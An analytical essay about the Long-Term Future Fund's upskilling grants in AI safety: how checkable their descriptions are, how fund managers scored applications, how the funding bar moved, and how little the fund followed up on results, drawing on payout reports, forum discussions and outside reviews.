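The improvement may also not have lasted. The descriptions of four of the last six skill-building grants include nothing that could be checked. One of these was a $30,000 grant in March 2024 for moving into an AI safety career "while working on AI safety projects". Six grants are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the fund's mid-2023 figures still hold.

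### Recipients without names

When a grant list names the recipient, an outsider can look up where that person works now and check whether they entered the field, even if the description states no output. This is possible for the $96,000 grant, which has a vague description but a named recipient. The $5,300 grant was for replicating a paper, but the list does not identify the paper or the recipient, so nobody outside the fund could find out whether the replication happened.

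In the first list, 22 of the 56 skill-building grants (39%) went to anonymous recipients, compared with 23% of the other grants. Only 12 of the 56 have both a named recipient and something a reader could check. The 2023–24 list is better on both counts. Four of its 20 skill-building grants went to anonymous recipients, and 12 have both a name and something to check. The $110,000 grant has neither.

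The fund made public reports optional for grantees in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021* payout report). From July to December of that year, 2 of 34 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). In the next report it was 52 of 327, or 16%, and in the one after that it was 13 of 141, or 9%. The reports leave out descriptions of these grants, so readers can't tell how many were for upskilling.

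There are decent reasons to let grantees stay anonymous. Zhang, a fund manager, said in 2023 that some people, especially those very early in their careers, didn't want to be publicly associated with effective altruism in exchange for a fairly small grant while they were still unsure what they would do next. He became somewhat less sympathetic over the following year. He thought the fund had meant anonymity for sensitive personal matters and dangerous information, but that some grantees may have asked for it just because having a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed with him.

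Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to measure a success rate. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 25% one takes about 33 grants, and the 2022–23 list names 33 people who received 34 skill-building grants between them. An outsider could trace all of them. But if people who were unsure of their plans were more likely to ask for anonymity, the named recipients would be more committed than the average grantee, and the outsider would overestimate the success rate. The fund knows who all the recipients are, so it could avoid this bias.

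The two lists show that three of those 33 people later received another grant with a more specific description. One went from $1,000 for a test of fit to $5,000 for work on Hubinger's experiment. Another went from $20,000 for research and a test of fit to $45,000 for work with Owain Evans, an established alignment researcher, and others. The third went from $16,000 for learning machine learning to $32,650 for continuing a research project begun in the MATS programme. The fund evidently still thought well of these three. The other 30 may have found jobs, got money elsewhere, stopped, or applied again without success, but the lists don't show which.

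### What the descriptions leave out

A short description can omit a condition that the fund imposed. In its write-up of the $71,000 grant for work on prediction markets, the LTFF said it expected the recipient to send EA Funds a written report. The table lists $138,000 to the same person in June 2022 for lobbying on the same subject and doesn't mention a report. Some of the 39 skill-building grants with nothing to check probably came with similar private expectations. The 70% is therefore the share that outsiders cannot check from the list, and the share with no stated aim at all must be lower.

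Grantees' progress reports would settle many of these cases, but the fund did not routinely publish them. It did use one for a $40,680 grant towards a master's degree at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues took from the student's report that the money had replaced part-time jobs, that the student had several new publications and offers from four of six PhD programmes, and that graduating early would leave some of the grant unspent. The student was one of a handful of grantees whose results appear in the write-ups, which the fund warned were "likely to be unrepresentative" of its average grant.

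The labels are unreliable as well. Eighteen of the 56 skill-building grants in the first list have the label "research stipend", and some of the grants sorted as research probably paid for study. In October 2022, for example, someone received a four-month "research stipend" of $11,500 in technical safety, machine learning and the supply chain for AI chips before joining an AI governance programme. Few people can do original research on three subjects in four months, so this looks more like preparation. If it was, and the 20 or so vaguest research grants were too, skill-building would rise from 56 grants to about 77, or 30% of the list, and from $1.2 million to about $1.9 million. None of the added grants' descriptions includes an output, so the share of skill-building grants that outsiders could check would fall from 30% to about 22%.

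The error could be the opposite for some grants. An applicant may write "upskilling" out of modesty about a serious project, or because they guess that the fund likes the word. The lists contain only successful applications, so they can't show whether calling a project upskilling made the fund more likely to accept it.

Extending the count beyond March 2024 would mean sorting grant descriptions one at a time. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download, holds 1,591 grants from all of its funds between 2017 and 2025, but it can be filtered by fund, date, grantee and size, not by purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* can't be added to the count because it describes fictionalised versions of grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund changed the details to protect applicants, and published the post to give donors a rough idea of what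 extra money would buy.

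## How the fund weighs the person against the project

Some critics suspect that the upskilling label helped weak projects win grants. Their concern is that a plan too weak to pass as research can pass as training, because nobody expects training to produce anything in particular. To judge whether they are right, we need to know how the fund's managers scored applications and what they turned down. The managers have written about both, and in their accounts the applicant often counts for more than the plan.

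### From a veto to an average score

In its early years the LTFF decided by committee. The managers combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus, according to the April 2019 payout report. One of them, answering a reader's question about how they managed conflicts of interest, said that any member could veto any grant.

By the end of 2020 the managers were averaging their scores, so a minority of excited managers could make a grant that most of the committee would not have chosen, as long as the others weren't strongly against it. Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, defended this method in a public Q&A that December as close to ideal for a fund that took risks.

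*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, an August 2023 post by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, describes how the Long-Term Future Fund scores applications. One fund manager, the principal investigator, looks into the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund pays if the average is above the funding bar. In principle, zero means that the grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score means that it would do harm even if it were free.

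In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a fund manager said that two or three people score each application, with more for large grants and close calls.

With so few scorers, one enthusiastic manager has a lot of influence, and how much depends on the bar. Suppose two managers score an application and one gives it the maximum of +5. With a bar of 2.0, the grant passes if the other scores it above −1, so it could pass even if the second manager thought it slightly harmful. With a bar of 2.5, the second score has to be above 0, and with a bar of 2.9, above 0.8.

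In practice, managers used the scale differently. One usually gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed mildly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. Another gave negative scores but offered to withdraw them if others felt strongly.

The scores were also rough. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar, and were less careful with those clearly above or below it. They rarely made explicit cost-benefit estimates. One manager more often compared an application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making, asking, for example, whether an application that cost three times as much was better than three such grants.

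Each manager gives a single score, which doesn't show how much came from the applicant and how much from the plan. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for an independent researcher. The report mentions the hypothesis he planned to test, but it justifies the grant by the quality of his earlier work and its influence on other researchers. When someone asked in 2023 what the fund looked for in junior applicants in AI governance, a manager replied that it depended on whether "the proposal or the person seems promising", so either could be enough.

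### A bar that moved with the money

The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. While it was 2.0, the fund had little need to ration its money. According to its December 2021 payout report, in the second half of that year it asked larger institutions for enough money to make every grant it thought good enough. Zhang recalls that in 2021 and 2022 the managers were, to some degree, trying to match Open Philanthropy's standard. They therefore judged a good application more against a fixed standard than against other applications.

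This changed after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been among the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. The managers estimated that the new bar of 2.5 would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly a month's spending, and had put on hold the lowest-scoring 40% of the applications good enough to fund.

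The 28% figure is based on the assumption that a score meant the same thing before and after the bar rose, which may not be quite right. A manager who scores applications by asking whether they should pass will tend to score the same application lower when money is short. If managers scored this way, the fund's standards rose by more than the change from 2.0 to 2.5 implies.

### Able people with unconvincing proposals

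The fund's August 2023 post was meant to show donors what an extra dollar would fund. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into 20 fictional grants. Each group corresponds to a funding bar, so the examples give a rough idea of what kinds of grants cleared each bar. The table includes the fictional grants that mention upskilling, learning new skills or moving into a different kind of work.

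| Money raised over six months | Bar | Fictional grants for learning or changing field |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety; $32,000 for a former research manager to recover from an injury and explore independent research |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $50 an hour for a cybersecurity PhD graduate to learn AI safety and do original research |
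| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to move into a new area after an earlier upskilling grant |
| $10 million | Lower than the fund had ever used | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research, with a budget for upskilling |

The fund would have supported the physics student even at its highest bar, ahead of most of the research projects in the post. The price may be part of the reason, since managers asked whether a grant was worth its cost. The student asked for less than $1,900 a month, while the computer scientist asked for about $7,100.

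Zhang also described a kind of borderline application. The applicant is a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a leading university who has shown some interest in the field and is more competent than average, but not exceptional. The managers don't find the proposal compelling. It might be a research project that excites the applicant's mentor but nobody at the fund, or a plan to take an introductory course on AI safety or to read and think about which global risks matter most before choosing a career. Zhang would think better of the applicant if there were a longer record, more signs of dedication or evidence of exceptional talent. He didn't say that a better proposal would help, though he may have taken that for granted.

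He guessed that the median application of this kind was a bit below the bar of 2.5 and just above the old bar of 2.0. If he was right, more than half of these applicants would have received money before November 2022, and fewer than half afterwards. His guess is the best evidence that weak proposals could pass, because he scored such proposals himself.

The $85,000 example is more awkward for the fund. The applicant had already received a grant for upskilling in machine learning safety "without substantial results" and now wanted a year to move into agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. The application would have passed at a bar of 2.0, but the fund would have rejected it in 2023, when the bar was at least 2.5. The $85,000 is nearly seven times the median for the 43 study-only grants in the 2022–23 list.

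Adam Gleave, then a manager of the fund, said in the 2020 session that the bar tended to be higher for renewals, because the fund was willing to take long shots but didn't want to renew a grant that clearly wasn't working. This safeguard may be weaker when an applicant proposes a different subject, since they can argue that the first one was wrong for them. That is sometimes true, and a test of fit is meant to find it out. But accepting the argument would let someone move from one subject to the next at the fund's expense.

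One fictional grant is limited evidence. Zhang blended real applications, so the disappointing first grant and the large request may have come from different people. The post also gives few details about each applicant's suitability, which the managers say mattered a great deal. Still, the words "without substantial results" suggest that the managers had some idea of what a failed upskilling grant looked like, even if they hadn't written it down beforehand.

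In November 2023 the fund described ten more fictional applications that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Three were for career moves. A software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000, half his previous salary, for six months of courses, interview preparation and experiments on a Go-playing neural network. Someone with less than three years' experience wanted $40,000 to meet more than 50 people working on AI governance and apply for jobs in Washington. The third wanted $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, to become eligible for US government work. Two of the other seven applicants had received earlier grants from the fund. One had produced a dataset and some initial analysis, and the managers rated the other's results as fairly successful but not in their top 5%. By then, respectable results from a first grant might not have been enough to get a second.

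The Long-Term Future Fund published nine more borderline cases in November 2024. Each has a specific project and an applicant with a record of relevant work, and none is for upskilling alone. The fund may have become less willing to pay for study, fewer people may have applied for that kind of grant, or the study applications may have been clearly above or below the bar that year.

### Testing the shielding charge

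If the charge is true, managers should score the same weak plan higher as training than as research. Zhang's account doesn't show this, because he put unexciting research projects and introductory courses in the same category and gave one estimate of how they scored. The fund also used one bar for everything, but managers could still have scored training leniently, since a request for time to study, unlike a research proposal, may contain no idea for them to find fault with.

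If the charge were right, we would also expect upskilling grants to cluster just above the funding bar, because a generous reading would have gotten them through. In the August 2023 post they are spread over several levels, but with only about five examples, this is weak evidence against the charge.

The grant lists allow a slightly better test, because grants just above the old bar should have been the first excluded when the bar rose. If skill-building grants had been twice as likely as others to be among the 28% that the new bar would have excluded, their share of the list should have fallen from about 20% in 2022 (38 of 186 grants) to about 15%. Instead, it rose to 24% in the first four months of 2023 (18 of 75). It was 16% on the following list, which runs to March 2024 and covers a period when the bar was sometimes higher still.

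The rise in early 2023 counts against the charge, but the later fall is about what we would expect if a moderate version of it were true. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and the mix of applications may have changed as more people applied. If upskilling requests had suddenly risen to half of all applications, for example, the share could have stayed the same even though the managers were rejecting many more of those requests.

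The posts support a complaint about how much the fund relied on personal promise. When money was plentiful, the fund usually approved able applicants with unconvincing proposals, whether they proposed research or study. The posts neither support nor rule out the claim that upskilling applications faced a lower bar than others.

The fund has the scores of rejected as well as successful applicants, so it could have settled this by comparing upskilling and research applications from people with similar records. With less work, it could have taken 40 old applications with weak plans, rewritten half of them as requests for training, and asked managers who hadn't seen them before to score all 40. Scoring the person and the plan separately would also have helped, because the fund could have checked a few years later which score better predicted who did useful work.

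### The case for backing people

A manager made the financial argument in the September 2023 session, when a reader asked how to compare doing research with donating money. The manager assumed that a researcher only just worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, funding that researcher indefinitely has a present cost of $1 million (100,000 ÷ 0.10), equivalent to about $1.6 million in 2028. Such a researcher would be worth $1–2 million in 2028 donations. A "decent number" of people might be worth ten times as much, and a few might conceivably be worth a hundred times as much. For many people who got grants near the fund's old margin, the manager thought the main benefit was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good, rather than the work they did during the grant.

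On these figures, a 2% chance of finding someone worth $10–20 million is worth $200,000 to $400,000, several times the cost of a six-month grant. The quality of the first project hardly affects this calculation except as evidence about the person, and a beginner's plan is poor evidence because they write it before they have learned much about the subject. But the figures leave out the cost of paying the person afterwards, and they support the grant only if the person would not have been found without it. They are also one manager's quick guesses, and the 2% here is illustrative.

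Gleave argued that organisations tend to avoid candidates who might be excellent but might not work out, because dismissing people is hard and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. A grant gives such a person time to build a portfolio, which makes them a safer hire. Asya Bergal agreed with a reader that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was not strong evidence against someone. If that is right, a fund manager has some reason to fund people whom employers have rejected. Gleave guessed in 2020 that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, and that their growth would overtake the supply of new people in three to seven years. In 2026, near the end of that period, EA Funds still thought that organisations were the limiting factor.

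Another reason to back people is that managers may be wrong about projects. Habryka repeatedly supported an alignment researcher despite disagreeing "pretty strongly" with the direction of his research. The fund gave this researcher $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved $220,000 for a further year of his own work. Habryka thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years. The researcher had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought would be fruitless. Habryka argued that it was more important to reward someone whose work showed him that he had been at least partly wrong than someone whose work had predictable effects.

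That is a strong argument for continuing to fund a person, and rejecting this researcher because one manager disliked the agenda would have been a mistake. But it is of limited help to a beginner, because Habryka was relying on several years of work he had read and could judge. An upskilling applicant usually has no such work, so the manager has to rely on the applicant's university, previous job and what other people say about them.

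Relying on references disadvantages strangers, who can still write good proposals. In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the former manager who complained about personal networks added that the fund was much less likely to notice promising people from outside the effective altruism community and the overlapping rationalist community, which is interested in clear reasoning. The manager had left for other reasons but did not return, partly because of doubts about moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

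The value of backing people also depends on how scarce money is. In February 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to three software engineers who were building Manifold Markets, a website where users bet play money on future events. Zhang's notes from the following month show that he was investing in the engineers, whom he compared to Google engineers, and in their teamwork, so he could recommend the grant without believing in play-money betting. In June 2023 he was still broadly glad that Manifold existed, but he was more confused about the value of the grant, partly because the field had less money and $200,000 had become much more costly to it.

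Fund managers disagreed about how long to support someone outside an organisation. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others were more worried about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent research. Upskilling grants are easier to defend on Gleave's view if they are short and lead to a job. Managers willing to support independent work for years can defend longer grants, but they need another way to tell whether the person is doing well, since no employer will assess them.

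### Why an applicant might ask for training

When managers reward personal promise, an applicant with good credentials and a weak idea may do better to leave the idea out and ask for training instead. Zhang's comments suggest that this would raise the score only slightly, because an unexciting project and an introductory course were rated about the same. Requests for training can also be smaller. In the 2022–23 list, the median study-only grant was about half the size of the median research grant.

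The upskilling label helps an applicant more after the award than before it. If a promised experiment never happens, outsiders can see the failure, but most of the skill-building descriptions in that list contained nothing an outsider could check. An applicant who doubts the project will work therefore has a reason to call it upskilling even if the label doesn't improve the chance of funding. This makes the shielding charge more plausible as a claim about how people judge grants afterwards than about how managers scored applications.

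This matters even if few applicants are cynical. Promising a result is risky for anyone new to a field, and "upskilling" is often the honest description. The 70% salary heuristic was meant to deter cynical applicants, or "grifters", but it doesn't distinguish a grifter from a sincere beginner who has little to show after six months, and the upskilling label fits both.

The managers knew that publishing so much about their decisions might help people game them. Zhang thought it probably did, and called this a conscious trade-off. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, changed its evaluators regularly, partly so that applicants couldn't learn to please them. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did little of this. In the August 2023 post, the LTFF discouraged applicants from copying its higher-rated examples, saying that this wouldn't improve their chances. Late in 2023, a reader suggested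 a public competition to predict which applications would succeed, so that applicants could modify theirs until they looked promising.

That advice is probably right about a project's topic, since a manager will still ask whether the applicant suits it. It is less reassuring about whether to call the project research or training, because an applicant could truthfully describe the same six months of reading papers and trying out experiments as either. A fund can remove most of the advantage of choosing one label over the other by asking both kinds of applicant what they will be able to show at the end.

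## How far results have been checked

Asking applicants what they will be able to show is useful only if someone checks at the end of the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund made its first upskilling grant in 2019 and closed in 2026. It does not seem to have published any study of how such grants turned out, though its managers said several times that they wanted to.

### What the fund said about follow-up

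In 2019 a reader asked whether the fund had a plan for following up on its grants, and what success would look like for each one. Oliver Habryka answered that he would like to do follow-ups, but the managers were short of time and a solid follow-up needed continuous engagement. He thought the fund might at some point employ someone half-time to contact grantees and help with write-ups. Until then, he would look closely at past grants when recipients reapplied, which he expected many to do. He did not say what success would look like.

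By December 2020, the fund required every grantee to report on how they had spent the money to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the fund's due diligence. Managers evaluated grantees' past work in detail when they asked for a renewal, and looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone very well or very badly. A manager said in a public Q&A that month that the fund wanted to evaluate grants more systematically. The manager added that many grants were too small to be worth evaluating in detail, so the fund would probably evaluate only a small percentage, and perhaps more as it grew.

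The manager also explained which grants would be worth checking. To improve its decisions, the fund would choose grants that had divided the managers or particularly excited them. To hold itself accountable, it would choose grants that donors had objected to or that involved a possible conflict of interest. These rules are sensible, but they leave out the ordinary upskilling grant of a few thousand dollars to a beginner about whom nobody felt strongly. The fund also couldn't calculate a success rate from grants chosen this way, because that requires checking either a random sample or every grant from a given period.

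In the same session, a reader asked whether the managers forecast the outcomes of their grants. Habryka said they had not done so historically. He said that a useful set of forecasts had taken him at least five to ten hours to write in his work on LessWrong, an online forum, and that five managers who disagreed easily would take a long time to settle on what to predict. His objection to detailed forecasts was a good one, since at five hours each, forecasts for the 263 grants that the fund made in the year to March 2023 would have taken about 1,300 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job.

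The objection was weaker against a less demanding proposal from the same discussion, that managers predict whether they would still be very excited about a grant in 12, 24 or 120 months. The person who suggested this admitted that managers could later talk themselves into a favourable answer, and preferred to have a trusted outsider score the grant out of ten. Another manager said they sometimes made informal notes of what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, which is close to stating in advance what would count as failure. Those notes would be valuable now, but the fund had no formal process for making them.

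In 2023 a reader of the special note on upskilling asked what fraction of recipients were doing impactful work in the field several years later. Caleb Parikh replied that the fund had nothing public, but that "some lightweight measures" it had taken internally suggested the grants were often pretty useful for speeding people up and getting them into impactful work, "in or outside of the specific area" they had studied. He hoped to share data in a few months. The fund was also evaluating the results of past grants and would look at upskilling grants in particular, though he didn't know when it would publish the evaluations. According to a further reply, the fund was trying to have outside groups do most of this work to reduce bias.

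Parikh did not describe the lightweight measures, so it is hard to know how reliable they are. Counting impactful work in any area as a success also makes failures harder to detect, because it includes recipients who left AI safety for another good cause.

The fund does not seem to have published the promised evaluation. It is not in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, which gives results for only a handful of grantees, or in the fund's November 2023 and November 2024 posts on borderline applications. Neither *Closing the LTFF* nor the launch post for the successor fund contains a review of past grants. When a critic published *Review of past grants* on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2024, a reader asked there whether EA Funds had any public process for looking back at its grants. Nobody linked to a study of upskilling. One commenter, who had looked into this for a 2022 contest,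 had found that EA Funds had never published a post-grant assessment and was almost certain that it had not done so since. Another, apparently an LTFF manager, was "quite sad" about the lack and would have made better public retrospectives a high priority, given more time. The fund may have finished its evaluation and shared it privately without showing its donors the figures.

### Who never applies again

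Habryka had good reason to review a grant when the recipient reapplied. The fund was deciding whether to give the person more money, so the manager had a motive to be careful. The review also took little extra work, because the manager had to read the new application anyway. But it missed everyone who never reapplied, and those people include most of the interesting cases among upskilling grants.

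A grant manager who relies on reapplications to check results sees few of the clearest successes or failures. The best result of six months spent learning machine-learning engineering is a job on a safety team, and someone who gets one has no reason to ask for another stipend. Neither does someone who gives up and goes back to a previous field such as physics. Most people who reapply want to continue independently, though some looked for a job and didn't find one.

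Two invented funds, each with 100 upskilling grants, illustrate the problem.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Took a job in the field and never reapplied | 25 | 5 |
| Reapplied after a good first grant | 15 | 15 |
| Reapplied after a poor first grant | 10 | 10 |
| Left the field and never reapplied | 50 | 70 |
| Success rate among people who reapplied | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate among all recipients | 40% | 20% |

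Both funds' managers would see 25 returning applicants, 15 of whom had done well, and would reach the same conclusion about upskilling. But at $50,000 a grant, Fund A would pay $125,000 for each success and Fund B $250,000.

The LTFF probably checked the results of only a minority of its skill-building grants. Of the 33 people named in its 2022–23 list as receiving these grants, three appear in the published lists with a later grant. The managers would also have reviewed anyone who reapplied unsuccessfully, but the lists omit those people. If returning applicants succeeded about 30% of the time, like applicants in general, then about ten of the 33 reapplied and the fund never looked closely at the other 23.

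The progress reports covered grantees who didn't seek another grant, but only while their grants lasted. According to a reply from the fund in the 2024 discussion, grantees sent a report every six months, so a six-month grant would produce only one. The fund could learn from that report whether someone had studied, but it would come too early to establish whether they entered the field.

Lack of time can't fully explain this habit. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, makes fewer and larger grants than the LTFF did and can spend longer on each. But Townsend, who examined Longview's grantmaking on behalf of the charity Giving What We Can, learned that it also checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant (*Evaluation report*, 2023).

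### Sempere's review of the early grants

The most systematic published check came from outside the fund. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and consulted few other people, partly to find out how much he could learn from public sources alone. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and judged the other 23.

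| Outcome | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| All grants judged | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. But Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate". Part of him found this disappointing, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He doesn't explain where the range comes from. It would fit if he had included the five omitted grants in the total, since 11 of 28 grants is 39% and $325,750 of $998,650 is 33%.

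Other ways of counting give very different rates. Only 26% of the grants did better than expected. Excluding the six with very little information, 65% met or beat expectations. One commenter preferred to exclude those six and noted that the rest split almost evenly between pleasant surprises, expected results and disappointments. The commenter concluded that the fund had predicted its results well. Another reader thought the results were too positive for the fund to have been taking enough risk.

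The disagreement is partly about what Sempere's categories measure. When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This is fair to grantees who changed course for good reasons, but it also lets the evaluator decide afterwards what counts as similarly valuable. The categories also don't record how much good each grant did. A commenter observed that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the good, so it can't show whether a few large successes justified the cost of the rest.

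Sempere published two of his individual verdicts as examples. One was for $39,000 to Robert Miles, whose average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000 over nine videos. Sempere called this more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors. The other was for $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow, which he judged as successful as expected. He relied on the organiser's account that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that the centre had then become financially independent.

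The six grants with little information averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the other 17, so they made up a larger share of the money than of the grants. Sempere was at first inclined to take a lack of information as a sign of failure, but he became less sure after following up some cases and finding work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. A lack of information would be even weaker evidence of failure for an upskilling grant, since a person can learn a lot without putting any of it online.

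When asked which types of grant had done well, he said that only one of the grants had been for upskilling. This was presumably the $10,000 grant of April 2019, although a reader of a later thread argued that a second early grant also qualified. Either way, his table includes too few upskilling grants to give a success rate for them, and a donor who applied the 48% or the 30 to 40% to the grants of 2022 would be using a rate from a different kind of grant. He also relayed commenters' warning that the fund had changed between 2018 and 2021.

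Two of his observations count against upskilling grants. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Individual researchers with little to show seemed to have had less well-defined plans, though he wondered whether he was judging plans as vague because they had failed. Upskilling applicants often have neither experience nor a precise plan. But experienced people may succeed more often because they would have succeeded without the money, so a fund that strictly favoured them might raise its success rate while making less difference.

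Sempere kept a longer version of his evaluation private, with a verdict and reasons for each grantee. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful. He expected some grantees to find a public verdict unfair, stressful or intrusive. People who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a negative review could make others treat them worse, even though most of them had taken a reasonable risk in good faith. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistake would harm an individual grantee. On the other hand, he thought publishing would help the community understand the fund better, and he asked forum users what they thought of the trade-off.

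These are strong reasons, but a commenter noted that without seeing which grants he had classed as failures, readers couldn't tell what a success rate of 30 to 40% meant or whether it was good for a fund of this kind.

### The game that never appeared

In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to a small games company to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* reported that a search for the game had found no mention of it outside the EA Funds website. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since stopped developing.

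The manager who evaluated the application replied that the grantee did not seem to have done very much with the money, which made the grant "bad in-retrospect", though something might still come of it. The manager probably wouldn't make the grant again, but thought that most early-stage projects of this sort come to nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. When the grant was made, the fund also had plenty of money and struggled to find good uses for it.

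The two sides continued to disagree about whether the grant had been reasonable, but they agreed within a few comments that there was no game. They could settle that point because the grant was meant to produce one. If the same $100,000 had paid for a year of upskilling in game design, the critic would have had nothing to search for, and the manager could have said that the recipient had probably learned a good deal.

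Even if the game had been finished, its influence would have been hard to check. Another commenter cited a successful game about an AI system that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, and knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of it. Others replied that they had met people who got safety ideas from it, and one said the ideas were easier to absorb after playing. Checking whether a product exists is much easier, and a grant that names one at least allows that check.

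The discussion also showed that the fund could do little about a disappointing result. It had not paid the $100,000 in stages, which the respondent from EA Funds conceded might have been a mistake. Its grant agreements often allowed it to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress, but the respondent was nervous about using the clause without "clear, upfront, mutually agreed definitions of satisfactory progress". The fund was more willing to reclaim money that a grantee had spent on something else. In this case the respondent believed that the grantee had worked the promised hours, and would have reconsidered if that turned out to be wrong. A stated failure condition therefore helps a funder enforce a grant as well as judge its results, because without one the funder can enforce little beyond the number of hours worked.

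The agreement for an upskilling grant may cover only hours of study. Tying payments to concrete criteria would help, and the fund was discussing this with several applicants. But according to the same reply, working out the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

The critic chose this example because the recipient was a company, and claimed to have found many others, some worse, including expensive career changes and independent researchers with no published papers. The post gives no count of these, so readers can't tell how typical they were, and published papers are the wrong test for someone paid to study. Choosing a company was considerate, and a commenter praised it. But a critic with the same scruples will always pick a grant to an organisation that promised something definite, so the grants criticised in public will tend to be the easiest to check.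 Upskilling grants to individuals escape public criticism because they promise little and because considerate critics prefer not to name the recipients.

### What Giving What We Can looked at

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and allocated it half the budget of its own fund for catastrophic risks. Its main reasons were that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, that the LTFF could use a lot more money, and that donors who wanted to reduce such risks had no clearly better option.

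The charity also wanted the LTFF to record more and better reasoning for its grants and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both weaknesses mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with a large increase in applications.

None of these findings is about what happened to the grantees. A good process makes good results more likely, but it can't show whether 10% or 25% of upskilling grants put someone into the field. "Top-rated" also meant less than it may seem. According to Townsend, Giving What We Can at first asked whether an evaluator reliably chose the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that standard if taken literally. It then asked whether any other option it had evaluated was clearly better, and for catastrophic risks in 2023 it had evaluated two.

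Townsend thought the LTFF's processes had more room for improvement than those of Longview's fund, but found no justifiable way to say which fund would make better use of an extra dollar. He also thought a donation to the LTFF was more likely to pay for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded, which matters a great deal for upskilling grants.

He acknowledged that the research team had little expertise in catastrophic risks and spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. He also noted that experts often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm, and that the field has no agreed measures of success. He disclosed that Giving What We Can and Longview's fund were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. EA Funds was then also part of Effective Ventures, so its evaluator was not fully independent.

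No second evaluation of the LTFF followed. Giving What We Can's 2024 round covered three other programmes, according to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. The charity later listed a re-evaluation of the LTFF among its next priorities, but the fund closed first. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity approached eight possible evaluators for catastrophic risks in 2026 and found only one ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. The charity will not apply its verdict on the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team. The 2023 recommendation therefore guided donors for almost three years based on about two weeks' work, with no published review of outcomes.

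### What checking costs

The Long-Term Future Fund usually cited a lack of staff time for not doing more to check results, and this was a real constraint for part-time managers with a growing number of applications. Bergal explains in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the fund was overwhelmed with evaluating applications. She thought making more good grants was more valuable than adding to the community's shared knowledge. She also thought letting grantees opt out of public reporting had brought in better opportunities.

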